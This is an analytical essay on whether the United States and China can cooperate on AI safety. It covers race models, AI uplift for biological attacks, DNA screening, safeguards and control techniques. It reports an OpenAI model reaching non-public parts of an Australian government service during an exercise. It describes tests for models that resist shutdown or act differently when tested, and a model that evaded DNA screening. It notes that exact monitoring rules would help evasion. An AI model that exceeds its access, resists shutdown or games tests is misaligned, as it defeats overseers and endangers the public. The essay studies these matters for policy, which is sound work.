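*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of an AI race, predates the current rivalry. In the model, several teams compete, each with a randomly assigned level of capability. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI avoids disaster with a probability equal to the winner's safety level. "Enmity" measures how much each team would mind another's success, from 0 (it doesn't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

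The paper's formulas give the following chances of disaster if the largest possible difference in capability is worth as much as dropping all precautions.

| What teams know | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, 2026) supports the general rule with a newer model, in which splitting an industry among more developers shifts its resources towards speed. The United States and China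 each have several leading developers, so a promise between the two governments would do little if it left those companies racing one another.

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capability, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to cut precautions. On this view, American and Chinese officials might make the race worse by comparing their most advanced models. But the table also shows a partial exception. When there is less enmity, it is safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. This exception is relevant because real developers already know a good deal about their own capability.

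The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model also choose their precautions once and can't respond to each other. In two models by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, rivals can respond, and secrecy is the greater danger. Both papers are about companies, though they suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two developers can change speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. They race when the risk is low, hold back when it is high, and may do either when it is in between. If developers can hide new capabilities for a while, restraint is harder to sustain, because one that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

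Their other paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), is about developers that can stop racing for good. If news of a stop travels slowly, both may race until disaster, even though each would have stopped had it known the other would. They will certainly race until disaster if each has little trust that the other is rational. When trust is moderate, faster news can backfire, because it gives each side a reason to wait for the other to stop first.

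These models suggest that evidence of a rival's actions is more useful than evidence of its capabilities, but the two are hard to separate in practice. *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends that governments exchange both the locations of major data centres and updates on their most advanced systems, so that each can judge whether the other is close to something catastrophic. This information could calm a government or alarm it, depending on what it learned.

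### Reasons to talk without limits

Even two countries in a prisoner's dilemma would not want to fight a war by mistake, and either could warn the other of an accident without slowing its own AI development. This is the strongest argument for talks because it holds for every value of D in the example.

Both countries are also exposed to terrorists and criminals who could misuse AI. Xiao calls misuse by non-state actors the clearest opportunity for early cooperation, and preventing it was the purpose Bessent gave for the talks in May. Both countries share this interest, although China would give up more by holding back open-weight models.

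Some former American officials make a more self-interested case. Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that talks show Americans where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), she added that a country that shut itself out could not understand China's vulnerabilities, let alone exploit them. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too. Talks give them the same chance to learn about American weaknesses, and they will say less if they think the American delegation has come to look for China's.

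### The case against

Many Americans believe that a lead in AI is the best protection. Trump has written that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued more carefully in 2024 that a country well ahead of its rivals can give up some of its lead to work on safety, while one with a competitor close behind cannot. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports him, since the leading team's level of safety rises in proportion to its lead when every team's capability is public. Roussel and colleagues likewise find that the pressure to race is greatest when two countries are nearly level.

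Rendall and colleagues reply that Aschenbrenner's plan depends on several things going right. The United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking China into a preventive war, and then persuade or force Beijing to accept American safety rules. It would also have to use its lead to work on safety, in which they think the Trump administration has shown little interest. This last point is the most damaging, because a lead gives a country time for safety work but doesn't ensure that it will do any. A country can also try to stay ahead while exchanging warnings about accidents, so Aschenbrenner's argument counts much more against limits on AI development than against talks.

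Another objection is that talks would give the rival time to catch up. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) estimates how long that would take if the leader paused. In his scenario, the follower is six months behind and initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. When the leader stops, the follower gradually runs out of ideas to copy and takes 12 months to catch up. With as much compute as the leader, it would take only 4.4 months. Gan chose his assumptions for illustration, but the results suggest that a leader could keep its lead through a short pause but not a long one.

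The September agreement contains no pause, and American companies can keep working while diplomats meet. Talks would give China time only if Washington delayed other measures for their sake. That could happen, since Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue. The request applies to both governments, but it would probably constrain the United States more because Washington relies heavily on export controls. A short delay before each meeting would matter little, but repeated delays could add up.

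The hardest objection to answer is that restraint would be one-sided. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium on superintelligence would "hand an enormous advantage to China", according to Roussel and colleagues. Their model includes a case in which the leading country pauses for fear of catastrophe and the trailing country races to overtake it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the trailing country also keeps racing until it catches up, even when both sides follow a strategy of restraint. A leader that held back would therefore have to watch its rival catch up, which any American president would find difficult to defend.

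Supporters of cooperation can reply that they want both countries to show restraint, with each free to resume if the other cheats. In Gan's model such an agreement can hold, but only while each side has time to respond to a secret advance. Because compute keeps growing during a pause, the time a cheating follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. The objection therefore holds against any agreement that relies on promises alone. An agreement with inspections could survive it if the inspections revealed cheating quickly enough.

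*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on preventing a strategic disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than choose between winning the race and slowing it. For instance, the country could make its AI industry more resilient. Much of this strategy needs no agreement with China, and it would leave the United States less exposed if an agreement failed.

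### Is China racing towards superintelligence?

The argument so far has assumed that both countries want to reach the most powerful AI first, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is in such a race. They see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find that China does not, at least in public, act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in light regulation. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, did take the race seriously, and in 2024 it recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to develop AGI.

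Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China has a different strategy, which prioritizes spreading AI through the economy while Americans concentrate on the frontier. Chinese developers often publish their model weights, which fits this strategy better than a secret effort to build superintelligence first, because publishing gives competitors the results.

Some evidence suggests that China is racing, though most of it concerns companies. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Xiao notes that DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and a co-founder of Z.ai, Tang Jie, have recently discussed AGI in public, though they emphasised safety testing and responsible use. None of this shows that the Chinese government has ordered a race. But a secret programme would leave few public traces, and a shortage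 of compute may be holding China back more than any lack of ambition.

It seems that some Chinese companies are aiming for superintelligence and that nobody outside the government can be sure how far Beijing shares their goal. American policy has to allow for misjudging Beijing in either direction. In the example with a D of 400, a country that restrains itself while its rival races gets −46, instead of the −35 it would get by racing too. If it races against a rival that would have restrained itself, and the rival then follows, both get −35 instead of the 42 they would get if both held back.

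## Could they act together against AI-assisted biological attacks?

The United States and China could probably cooperate against biological attacks by terrorists and other private groups, because an epidemic would hurt both countries. Cooperation on research in government labs would be much harder, because each government distrusts the other's labs. The most promising joint measure is to screen orders for synthetic DNA, which would not require either country to reveal anything about its AI models.

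### A shared interest, up to a point

An infectious disease can reach any country, wherever it is released. COVID-19 killed more than a million Americans, and China restricted daily life for almost three years to contain it. AI could give small groups, or even individuals, abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither country would benefit from that. It also reports that Chinese and American experts already discuss AI and biology in Track 2 talks. R. David Edelman, an American participant in one such dialogue, described biological risks as a shared concern in *From Geneva*, a Brookings podcast episode from July 2026.

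Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, doubts that this is enough for an agreement. The Cuban Missile Crisis left American and Soviet leaders with a common fear of nuclear war, and he sees no equivalent for AI. He thinks China believes it can manage the risks without pausing development. He also argues that biological weapons are hard to use because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI doesn't change this.

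Lewis's point about use applies better to governments than to a group that wants mass death and does not fear for its own members. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make biological weapons in the 1990s and failed, largely because it lacked the skill that an AI model might provide. Lewis is probably right that the two governments lack a common fear, but they could screen DNA orders or compare tests without pausing AI development. These steps are much narrower than the ban on AI-made biological weapons that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed.

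### Suspicion about state laboratories

Both countries have joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons but has no inspectors. For years, the US State Department has raised concerns about Chinese military research with possible weapons uses. China denies the charge, and its officials have made similar accusations about American military laboratories.

The dispute over the origins of COVID-19 has made this worse. In January 2025 the CIA judged, with low confidence, that the pandemic was more likely to have started with research than with natural infection. That April, the White House promoted the laboratory theory on its website, and the Chinese government published a white paper suggesting that the virus might have appeared in the United States first. In May, Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous virus research in China. The two governments would therefore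 be discussing joint work on pathogens while their accusations against each other remained unresolved.

Competition over AI could add to the suspicion. *Trump-Xi Summit*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, applies the security dilemma to biology. If the United States shuts China out of its best models, Chinese leaders may wonder whether Americans would use their lead to develop a biological weapon. The article gives no evidence that they think this now. If they came to suspect this, Washington would find it hard to reassure them, because the same tools serve both vaccine and weapons research.

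Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the first detailed evidence from a company, describes five cases in which people used its models for work that could support biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, several of them at state-linked institutions, and none involved terrorists. In one case, a platform gave dozens of life scientists, some with military connections, covert access to American models. Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm, and it does not name the countries involved, so the cases are not evidence against China. But they show that a company can struggle to tell ordinary science from a weapons programme, even after reading thousands of a user's messages. An agreement limited to "non-state actors" would leave out the kind of activity Anthropic found.

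### How much does AI help a novice?

The largest public trial of biological uplift found no significant effect on its main measure. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading American models of mid-2025, with the models' biological filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

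The participants worked for eight weeks in a real laboratory, without human guidance, on tasks that together imitate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a type of virus not known to cause disease. They mainly measured whether each participant completed all three core tasks, one of which was cell culture (keeping cells alive outside the body).

| Result | With AI | Internet only | Chance of a result this favourable to AI if it made no difference |
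|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 76% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 6% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 of 39 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 2.5% |

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. Pooling the results for all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the models often gave wrong answers when participants needed specific genetic sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

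AI helped far more when the work was on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and design problems. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had also taken, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use AI. The models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

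The two studies are compatible. A beginner can learn from a model why an experiment might have failed, but may not notice what went wrong or have the manual skill to fix it. Mid-2025 models seem to have removed much of the knowledge barrier but much less of the practical one. About 94% of the participants did not finish the core tasks, even though they worked with a harmless virus in a fully equipped laboratory, which also counts against Lewis's remark that biological weapons are easy to create.

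Models have improved since then. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested OpenAI's latest flagship model before its release in November. The group's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model a score of about 61% on a test of practical virology questions, where the expert baseline is 21.6%. Astra did better than its predecessor on some tests and worse on others, so SecureBio found no sudden jump. The scores exclude questions the model refused, and they measure its knowledge rather than what a member of the public could get from it.

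Anthropic tested whether its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, could help experts, who already have the practical skills. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. In one exercise, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. But no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model kept misjudging which ideas were new or important. It seems to save experts a good deal of time without yet giving them good judgment. Most of this evidence comes from estimates by participants and graders, which are weaker than a comparison with a control group.

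### Where the companies draw the line

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, places the model above the first threshold and below the second, "with some uncertainty". In November the company reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2.

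OpenAI rates its two newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, "High" for biological and chemical capability, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, "High" roughly matches CB-1, and the next level, "Critical", covers help with new threats. Both companies therefore treat their best models as able to help a novice with a known weapon, partly as a precaution. Anthropic could show that its 2025 models were well below the level of danger, but it says it can no longer give that assurance.

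The higher threshold is difficult to test. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 is probably below it, but he asks what score would have put the model above it and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* finds that Anthropic's most recent automated test for CB-2 dates from May 2026, and urges the company to develop new tests with outsiders. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) records that the company has also changed the threshold.

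### What Chinese developers and institutes publish

Chinese institutes have published more on biological risk than Chinese companies have. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, released tests of Chinese and American models. Its framework sets a yellow line as an early warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. The laboratory found no model past the red line, but could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry. That November, Concordia AI launched a website to compare models on biological and other risks.

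Chinese companies have been less open. In May 2024 Z.ai, then called Zhipu, joined Western developers in promising to publish risk thresholds by February 2025, but it missed the deadline. In February 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said DeepSeek's model had done worse than almost any other in Anthropic's test of whether models give out rare information about biological weapons. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, which has since replaced that model. But without published results from the Chinese companies, outsiders have little evidence to check his claim against.

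The Chinese government recognises the danger. The second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological and other weapons. The framework is guidance rather than law, but it gives Chinese officials an approved text to cite if Americans raise the subject.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Most laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order from a genetic sequence the customer sends. Companies that screen orders compare each sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check that the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. Screening would stop some novices from turning advice into a physical pathogen, whether the advice came from a closed model, an open-weight model or a textbook.

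American law covers only part of the market. A 2024 White House framework required researchers with federal funding to buy DNA from companies that screen orders, but it did not bind privately funded buyers. In May 2025 Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and the office missed the deadline. Members of Congress have introduced bills to require screening more widely. China's Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, makes buyers register certain controlled biological materials and forbids individuals to own them. It does not explicitly require DNA companies to check every sequence. Many large companies in both countries screen voluntarily.

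Voluntary screening of DNA orders misses a lot. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies filled disguised orders they should have questioned. Some laboratories also have machines that make DNA on site, and a state programme would not need to buy from a supplier. AI may weaken screening further. SecureBio tested how well a version of Astra without safeguards could evade commercial screening software, and the model scored about 70%. The public version refused every such request.

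Both governments could require screening at home and let a neutral body check it with test orders. The results would show how often companies in each country fail, without anyone having to inspect a laboratory or examine an AI model. The two sides would also need a way to confirm that each other's customers are legitimate, since an American company cannot easily check whether a buyer works at a Chinese university. That would require some trust, but much less than exchanging research on pathogens.

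### Common thresholds before release

The governments could also agree on how much help with biological attacks is too much for a model to give, and have companies test for it before release. The CB-1 and "High" thresholds are already similar enough to serve as a starting point. This would mainly stop companies from unknowingly releasing a dangerous model that they had never tested for this risk.

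Neither country's rules go that far. CAISI has tested American models under voluntary agreements with developers since 2024. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, including help with biological weapons, but lets them choose their own thresholds. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many services offered to the public to pass a security assessment, but the technical standard for that assessment mostly covers illegal and politically sensitive content.

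A test before release would miss dangers that appear later. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a general model combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that neither shows alone. Users can also retrain an open-weight model after it has passed the test.

The United States could check China's compliance more easily than China could check America's, because Americans can download Chinese open-weight models and run their own tests. Chinese testers can use closed American models only through the companies' filters, if they have access at all. SecureBio could measure Astra's full abilities because OpenAI gave it versions without safeguards, but OpenAI is unlikely to do the same for a Chinese institute. China would therefore have to trust American results unless both sides accepted a third party.

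Even the results are sensitive. A terrorist could use detailed scores to decide which model to use and for what. They could also use a list of failed safeguards to find weaknesses, at least until the company fixed them. SecureBio found that an early version of Astra, with its outer filters off, refused only 2% of requests for help evading DNA screening. It reported this to OpenAI, which fixed the problem, and SecureBio published the finding after Astra's release.

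The questions need protection too, because if they leak, developers may train on them and a high score will no longer mean much. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an OpenAI test that uses 21 unpublished experimental results, which a model is unlikely to have seen. Sharing these results would make the test less useful. Questions about the most dangerous pathogens may also reveal what a government's scientists know, and a suspicious rival could mistake that for weapons research. Officials could more safely compare how they design and grade tests, and whether a model passed.

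### Safeguards on closed models

For closed models, the two governments could agree on a minimum set of requests that every publicly available service must refuse. Anthropic already combines live filters with later monitoring, access restrictions and rewards for people who find flaws. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of the same underlying model. Fable has strong biological safeguards, while Mythos has looser ones for organisations that Anthropic has vetted.

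Filters work best against a novice who asks openly for something dangerous, but they can also limit the help an expert gets. One scientist in Anthropic's report spent weeks planning research on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Filters on the company's stronger models confined this work to its weakest models, and Anthropic judged most of the help they gave to be clerical.

These safeguards do much less against experts whose requests look like medicine. In two other cases, scientists redesigned toxins mostly without being blocked, because Anthropic had built its filter to keep novices away from known weapons. A stricter filter would also have blocked useful research. In August, Anthropic reduced Fable 5's blocks on biology requests by about 85% because too many of the blocked requests were harmless, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The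 model still blocked requests on riskier subjects such as virology.

Anthropic concludes that the most advanced biological abilities can be offered safely only to vetted users. Agreeing on this with China would be awkward because Anthropic does not offer its models there. Chinese scientists could not join its programme, which would give them a reason to use resellers or less careful competitors. A joint minimum standard would reduce that incentive if companies in both countries refused the same requests. Each government could check by sending test requests to the other country's public services and counting the refusals, although a company might recognise the testers and treat them differently.

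### Open-weight models

Since users can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, the governments could agree that companies must remove dangerous biological knowledge from a model before publishing its weights, or keep the weights private if the model's abilities exceed a threshold. Removal looks like a promising but incomplete safeguard. In a 2025 experiment, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and UK AISI left dangerous biology out of a small model's training data. The model resisted extensive later attempts to teach it the material, but could still use the information when someone included it in a question.

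No American law bars a company from publishing model weights on the grounds of biological risk. China's proposed export controls could be used to block publication on those grounds, and DeepSeek could add a biological test to its new approval step for releasing weights.

A ban at CB-1 may come too late. Anthropic treated several of its models as having reached CB-1 before December 2026, and open-weight models tend to catch up with closed ones within months. General ability is only a rough guide to ability in biology, but some open-weight models may already be near or above CB-1, and a ban would not affect copies that people have already downloaded. A ban at CB-2 could still come in time, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI reports that any of its models has reached that level. It would also restrict Chinese companies less, because they could keep publishing most of their models.

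A breach would be easy to spot because the model's weights would be public. It would be harder to agree on whether the model was above the threshold, though both sides could test the same file. The ban would not cover developers in other countries, and it would depend on companies protecting their unpublished weights from theft.

### Warning of attempted misuse

Finally, either government could use the incident channel to warn the other that someone is seeking help with a biological weapon. This would be most useful when a group that one company has refused tries another. The covert platform in Anthropic's report automatically sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected companies and government authorities, but the operator returned within days.

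One government might plausibly warn the other when a user's intent is clear and no government is involved. According to NTI, Google reported a case in 2026 in which a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon. If such a user were in China, Beijing would presumably want to know. But Washington would be unlikely to send a warning about a scientist at a Chinese state laboratory, because that would reveal that a suspected programme was being watched. And nobody else would see the requests of a person running a downloaded model on their own computer.

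No known US or Chinese law requires either government to pass such warnings to the other. California's law requires developers to report serious safety incidents to state officials, not to China. Compliance with an agreement to share warnings would be almost impossible to judge, because a silent government might have seen nothing or might have chosen not to share. The other side would find out only if a case later became public. The two governments could make it easier to share honestly by agreeing that a warning need not name the model or explain how the company noticed the user. They would also have to decide when to name the user, because doing so could expose that person to harm. Anthropic withheld the scientists' identities for this reason.

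## What can they share without helping each other compete?

The United States and China would lose little by comparing how they organise safety tests, helping repair software they both use, and discussing general ways to contain AI agents. They would each lose more by sharing test questions, details of unfixed flaws, or the techniques that get the best performance out of a model.

Sharing safety research can help a rival compete, because the research often makes a model more useful as well as safer. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and to follow ordinary instructions better. Sharing it can also reveal weaknesses, since an engineer who explains exactly how a company's filters work makes them easier to evade.

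Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, Americans should probably want even their adversaries to use it. This rule of thumb is sensible but hard to apply, partly because companies may give a safer model more work. Suppose a monitoring technique cuts serious accidents from four to three per million tasks. If a company then trusts its agents with two million tasks instead of one million, it will have six accidents instead of four.

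### Four risks and four kinds of research

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) identifies four risks. Joint work might advance AI everywhere, including its dangerous abilities. It might help the rival in particular, which worries the leading country most. It might expose secrets about something other than AI. For instance, researchers need to know where a power grid is weak to estimate how much damage AI-assisted hackers could do to it. Finally, joint work might let one side do harm, such as by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

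The paper rates four areas of research against these risks:

| Area | Advances AI everywhere | Helps the rival in particular | Exposes other secrets | Gives an opportunity for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols (shared rules and good practice) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification (ways to check claims about AI) | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
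| Evaluations (tests of models) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure (shared computers and software) | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Sharing protocols is least likely to help a rival compete, because they mostly contain what both sides already know, such as what counts as an AI incident. Working together on verification is also unlikely to help, since a method for proving how much compute a company used doesn't improve its model. But inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, and a rival that helped design the checks might build in a way to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying outsiders to look for backdoors.

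Sharing evaluations is riskier because tests for hacking or weapons skills draw on specialist knowledge. Shared infrastructure has the highest risk ratings overall because a computer cluster that runs safety experiments could also train a more powerful model.

These ratings are the authors' judgements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperation. A protocol may be safe to share because it contains little new. None of the 22 authors lists an affiliation with a Chinese institution, and officials in Beijing might rank the areas differently. For instance, if they wanted to hide how few advanced chips China had, they might find inspections more threatening than comparing tests.

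### Where the two countries' concerns overlap

Siddiqui and colleagues looked instead for topics on which the two countries already hold similar views. In April 2024 they collected 44 policy and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English read them line by line and extracted 430 passages about particular risks or ways of governing AI. Two authors then independently judged how closely the countries' positions matched, and settled disagreements by discussion.

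They found strong overlap between the two countries on the risks of unreliable systems and of users knowing too little about how systems work. Both countries also favoured consulting a range of experts and companies and using AI to improve safety. The overlap was moderate on dangerous capabilities, cyber security and model testing, and weak on privacy, liability and information disclosure.

"Moderate" covers some large differences. Documents from both countries discussed AI-assisted hacking and the theft of model weights, but loss of control came up far more often in the American ones. On chemical weapons, the Americans asked whether AI made them easier to build than existing tools did. A Chinese state-linked institute grouped hazardous chemicals with gambling and pornography as content a model should not produce. Two delegations could therefore agree to test for chemical risks and produce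 results they could not compare.

The study also reflects the situation in early 2024. Executive-branch documents supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, and the most important of them, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, is no longer in force. Chinese experts now regularly raise loss of control. China may therefore share more of the American concerns about catastrophic risks than the study found, but it may be less certain that the US government still holds them.

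For official talks, Siddiqui and colleagues recommend tests of capabilities that matter for national security, a kind of work that Bucknall and colleagues consider harder to share. They would leave reliability to standards bodies and watermarking to industry groups. This division makes sense because companies and engineers can handle many of the safer topics without their governments, so officials are most useful on topics that are risky to discuss.

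Former US officials doubt that talks would get far on most topics. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel asked seven of them, and six experts from Track 2 or AI safety, to rate the chance of a productive dialogue on 12 topics. The former officials rated only two as more likely than not to succeed: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The other experts were more optimistic about almost everything. The poll is only a rough guide, because Kimmel, a former diplomat, recruited most of the participants through his own contacts. But the officials' doubts should be taken seriously because they had seen earlier talks with China fail.

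### A test, a software flaw and a control technique

To test whether a model would resist human control, American researchers might put it to work in a simulated company, let it discover that engineers plan to shut it down, and record what it does. They could describe the scenario and the scoring to Chinese researchers without revealing anything about weapons. Both countries also need to know how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. Sheehan suggested this topic at a Brookings event in October, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

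The researchers should be more careful with elicitation, the techniques testers use to find out the most a model can do. As Bucknall and colleagues point out, telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its performance on many tasks, and some developers now include that instruction in their products. A new technique of this kind could help a competitor as much as a tester.

Tests of hacking ability are even harder to share. An American executive order of June 2026 created a classified benchmark for deciding which models have advanced cyber capabilities, so American officials could not tell their Chinese counterparts where the threshold lies. Work on nuclear security suggests a possible compromise. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) describes how American government laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top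 Secret setting since 2024. The tests are secret, but the laboratories and Anthropic also built a filter together, and other developers can learn the method behind it. The United States and China could likewise share a safeguard while keeping the test that led to it secret, much as they could compare the design of biological tests without exchanging detailed results.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted that by May 2026, Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had found software flaws that human experts had missed for decades. Telling a rival about such a flaw would not improve its AI models, but the rival could use the flaw in an attack before everyone had installed a fix. The rival would also learn something about what the other side's models can find.

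If the flaw is in an open-source program used in both countries, the finder can report it to the program's maintainers. The fix they publish protects Chinese users too, even though Anthropic has given no Chinese organisation access to Mythos. The two governments could promise to encourage such reports without exchanging any secrets.

The choice is harder if only Chinese power companies use the software. The US National Security Agency has an offensive mission as well as a defensive one, and reporting the flaw would give up a possible way into Chinese networks. The US would still have an economic reason to report it. Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* cites a warning that a cyberattack on much of China's manufacturing could disrupt the world as COVID-19 did. But a government would probably report the flaw only if it expected criminals to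 find it soon.

Control techniques look easier to share than tests or unfixed flaws. One is to have a second model watch an AI agent and block suspicious actions. Another is to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop it from reaching outside systems. These precautions matter to other countries too. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed patients' records.

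Neither government gains much if the other's agents escape, since they could end up anywhere. Bucknall and colleagues also think that comparing control systems carries less risk than testing the models themselves. The main drawback of sharing is commercial, because a company with better controls can trust its agents with more valuable work. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. The locks were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. The general design of a sandbox could be just as safe to share, but sharing the exact rules of a company's monitoring system would help anyone who wanted to evade it.

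### Exchange or negotiation?

Experts also disagree about whether officials should only compare methods or also try to agree on limits. MacCarthy and Schonander want specialists to exchange technical practice regularly, without bargaining. Their shortlist of topics covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, and errors such as defective code that could damage critical infrastructure. They would keep open-source policy, export controls, and Chinese access to American models off the agenda. Each country could use what it learned immediately, and neither could accuse the other of breaking a promise. But neither would have to act on what it learned, so a company could still publish dangerous model weights.

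Sheehan proposes "AI safety in parallel", in which each country would reduce risks for its own reasons, whatever the other did. MacCarthy and Schonander have largely adopted the idea. Sheehan adds that officials who know nothing about the other side's precautions will assume there are none. Talks can show whether a government's experts have thought seriously about a danger, though they can't prove that the government is honest. Sheehan also expects Americans to learn something from China's system for registering and testing models.

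Sheehan rejects trading safety measures for chips, because a government that accepted tests only as a concession would carry them out half-heartedly. His approach works best where a country would suffer from its own carelessness, and less well where the harm would fall mostly on foreigners, as it might if criminals abroad misused an open-weight model. He acknowledges that parallel action may not be enough, and would welcome binding agreements as a bonus.

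Others are wary of any binding commitments. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and voluntary norms, but warns that finance ministries may negotiate formal commitments because such commitments look like summit achievements. This matters because the US Treasury leads the American side.

The industry analyst Paul Triolo, quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander, goes further and proposes a crisis management mechanism, along with red lines on AI-enabled cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. With red lines, each government would have a standard for judging the other and would know in advance which actions might provoke a response. But someone has to decide when a country has crossed one. According to Asia Society, CAISI has the most testing expertise in the US government but cannot block a model's release, while China has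 no clearly empowered evaluator of frontier risks.

Red lines in cyberspace have a poor record. In 2015 the two governments promised not to support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Kimmel calls the promise short-lived and unenforceable, because neither side trusted the other to judge what a hacker intended. A ban on AI-enabled attacks would be even harder to apply, because the victim would also have to show that the attacker had used AI.

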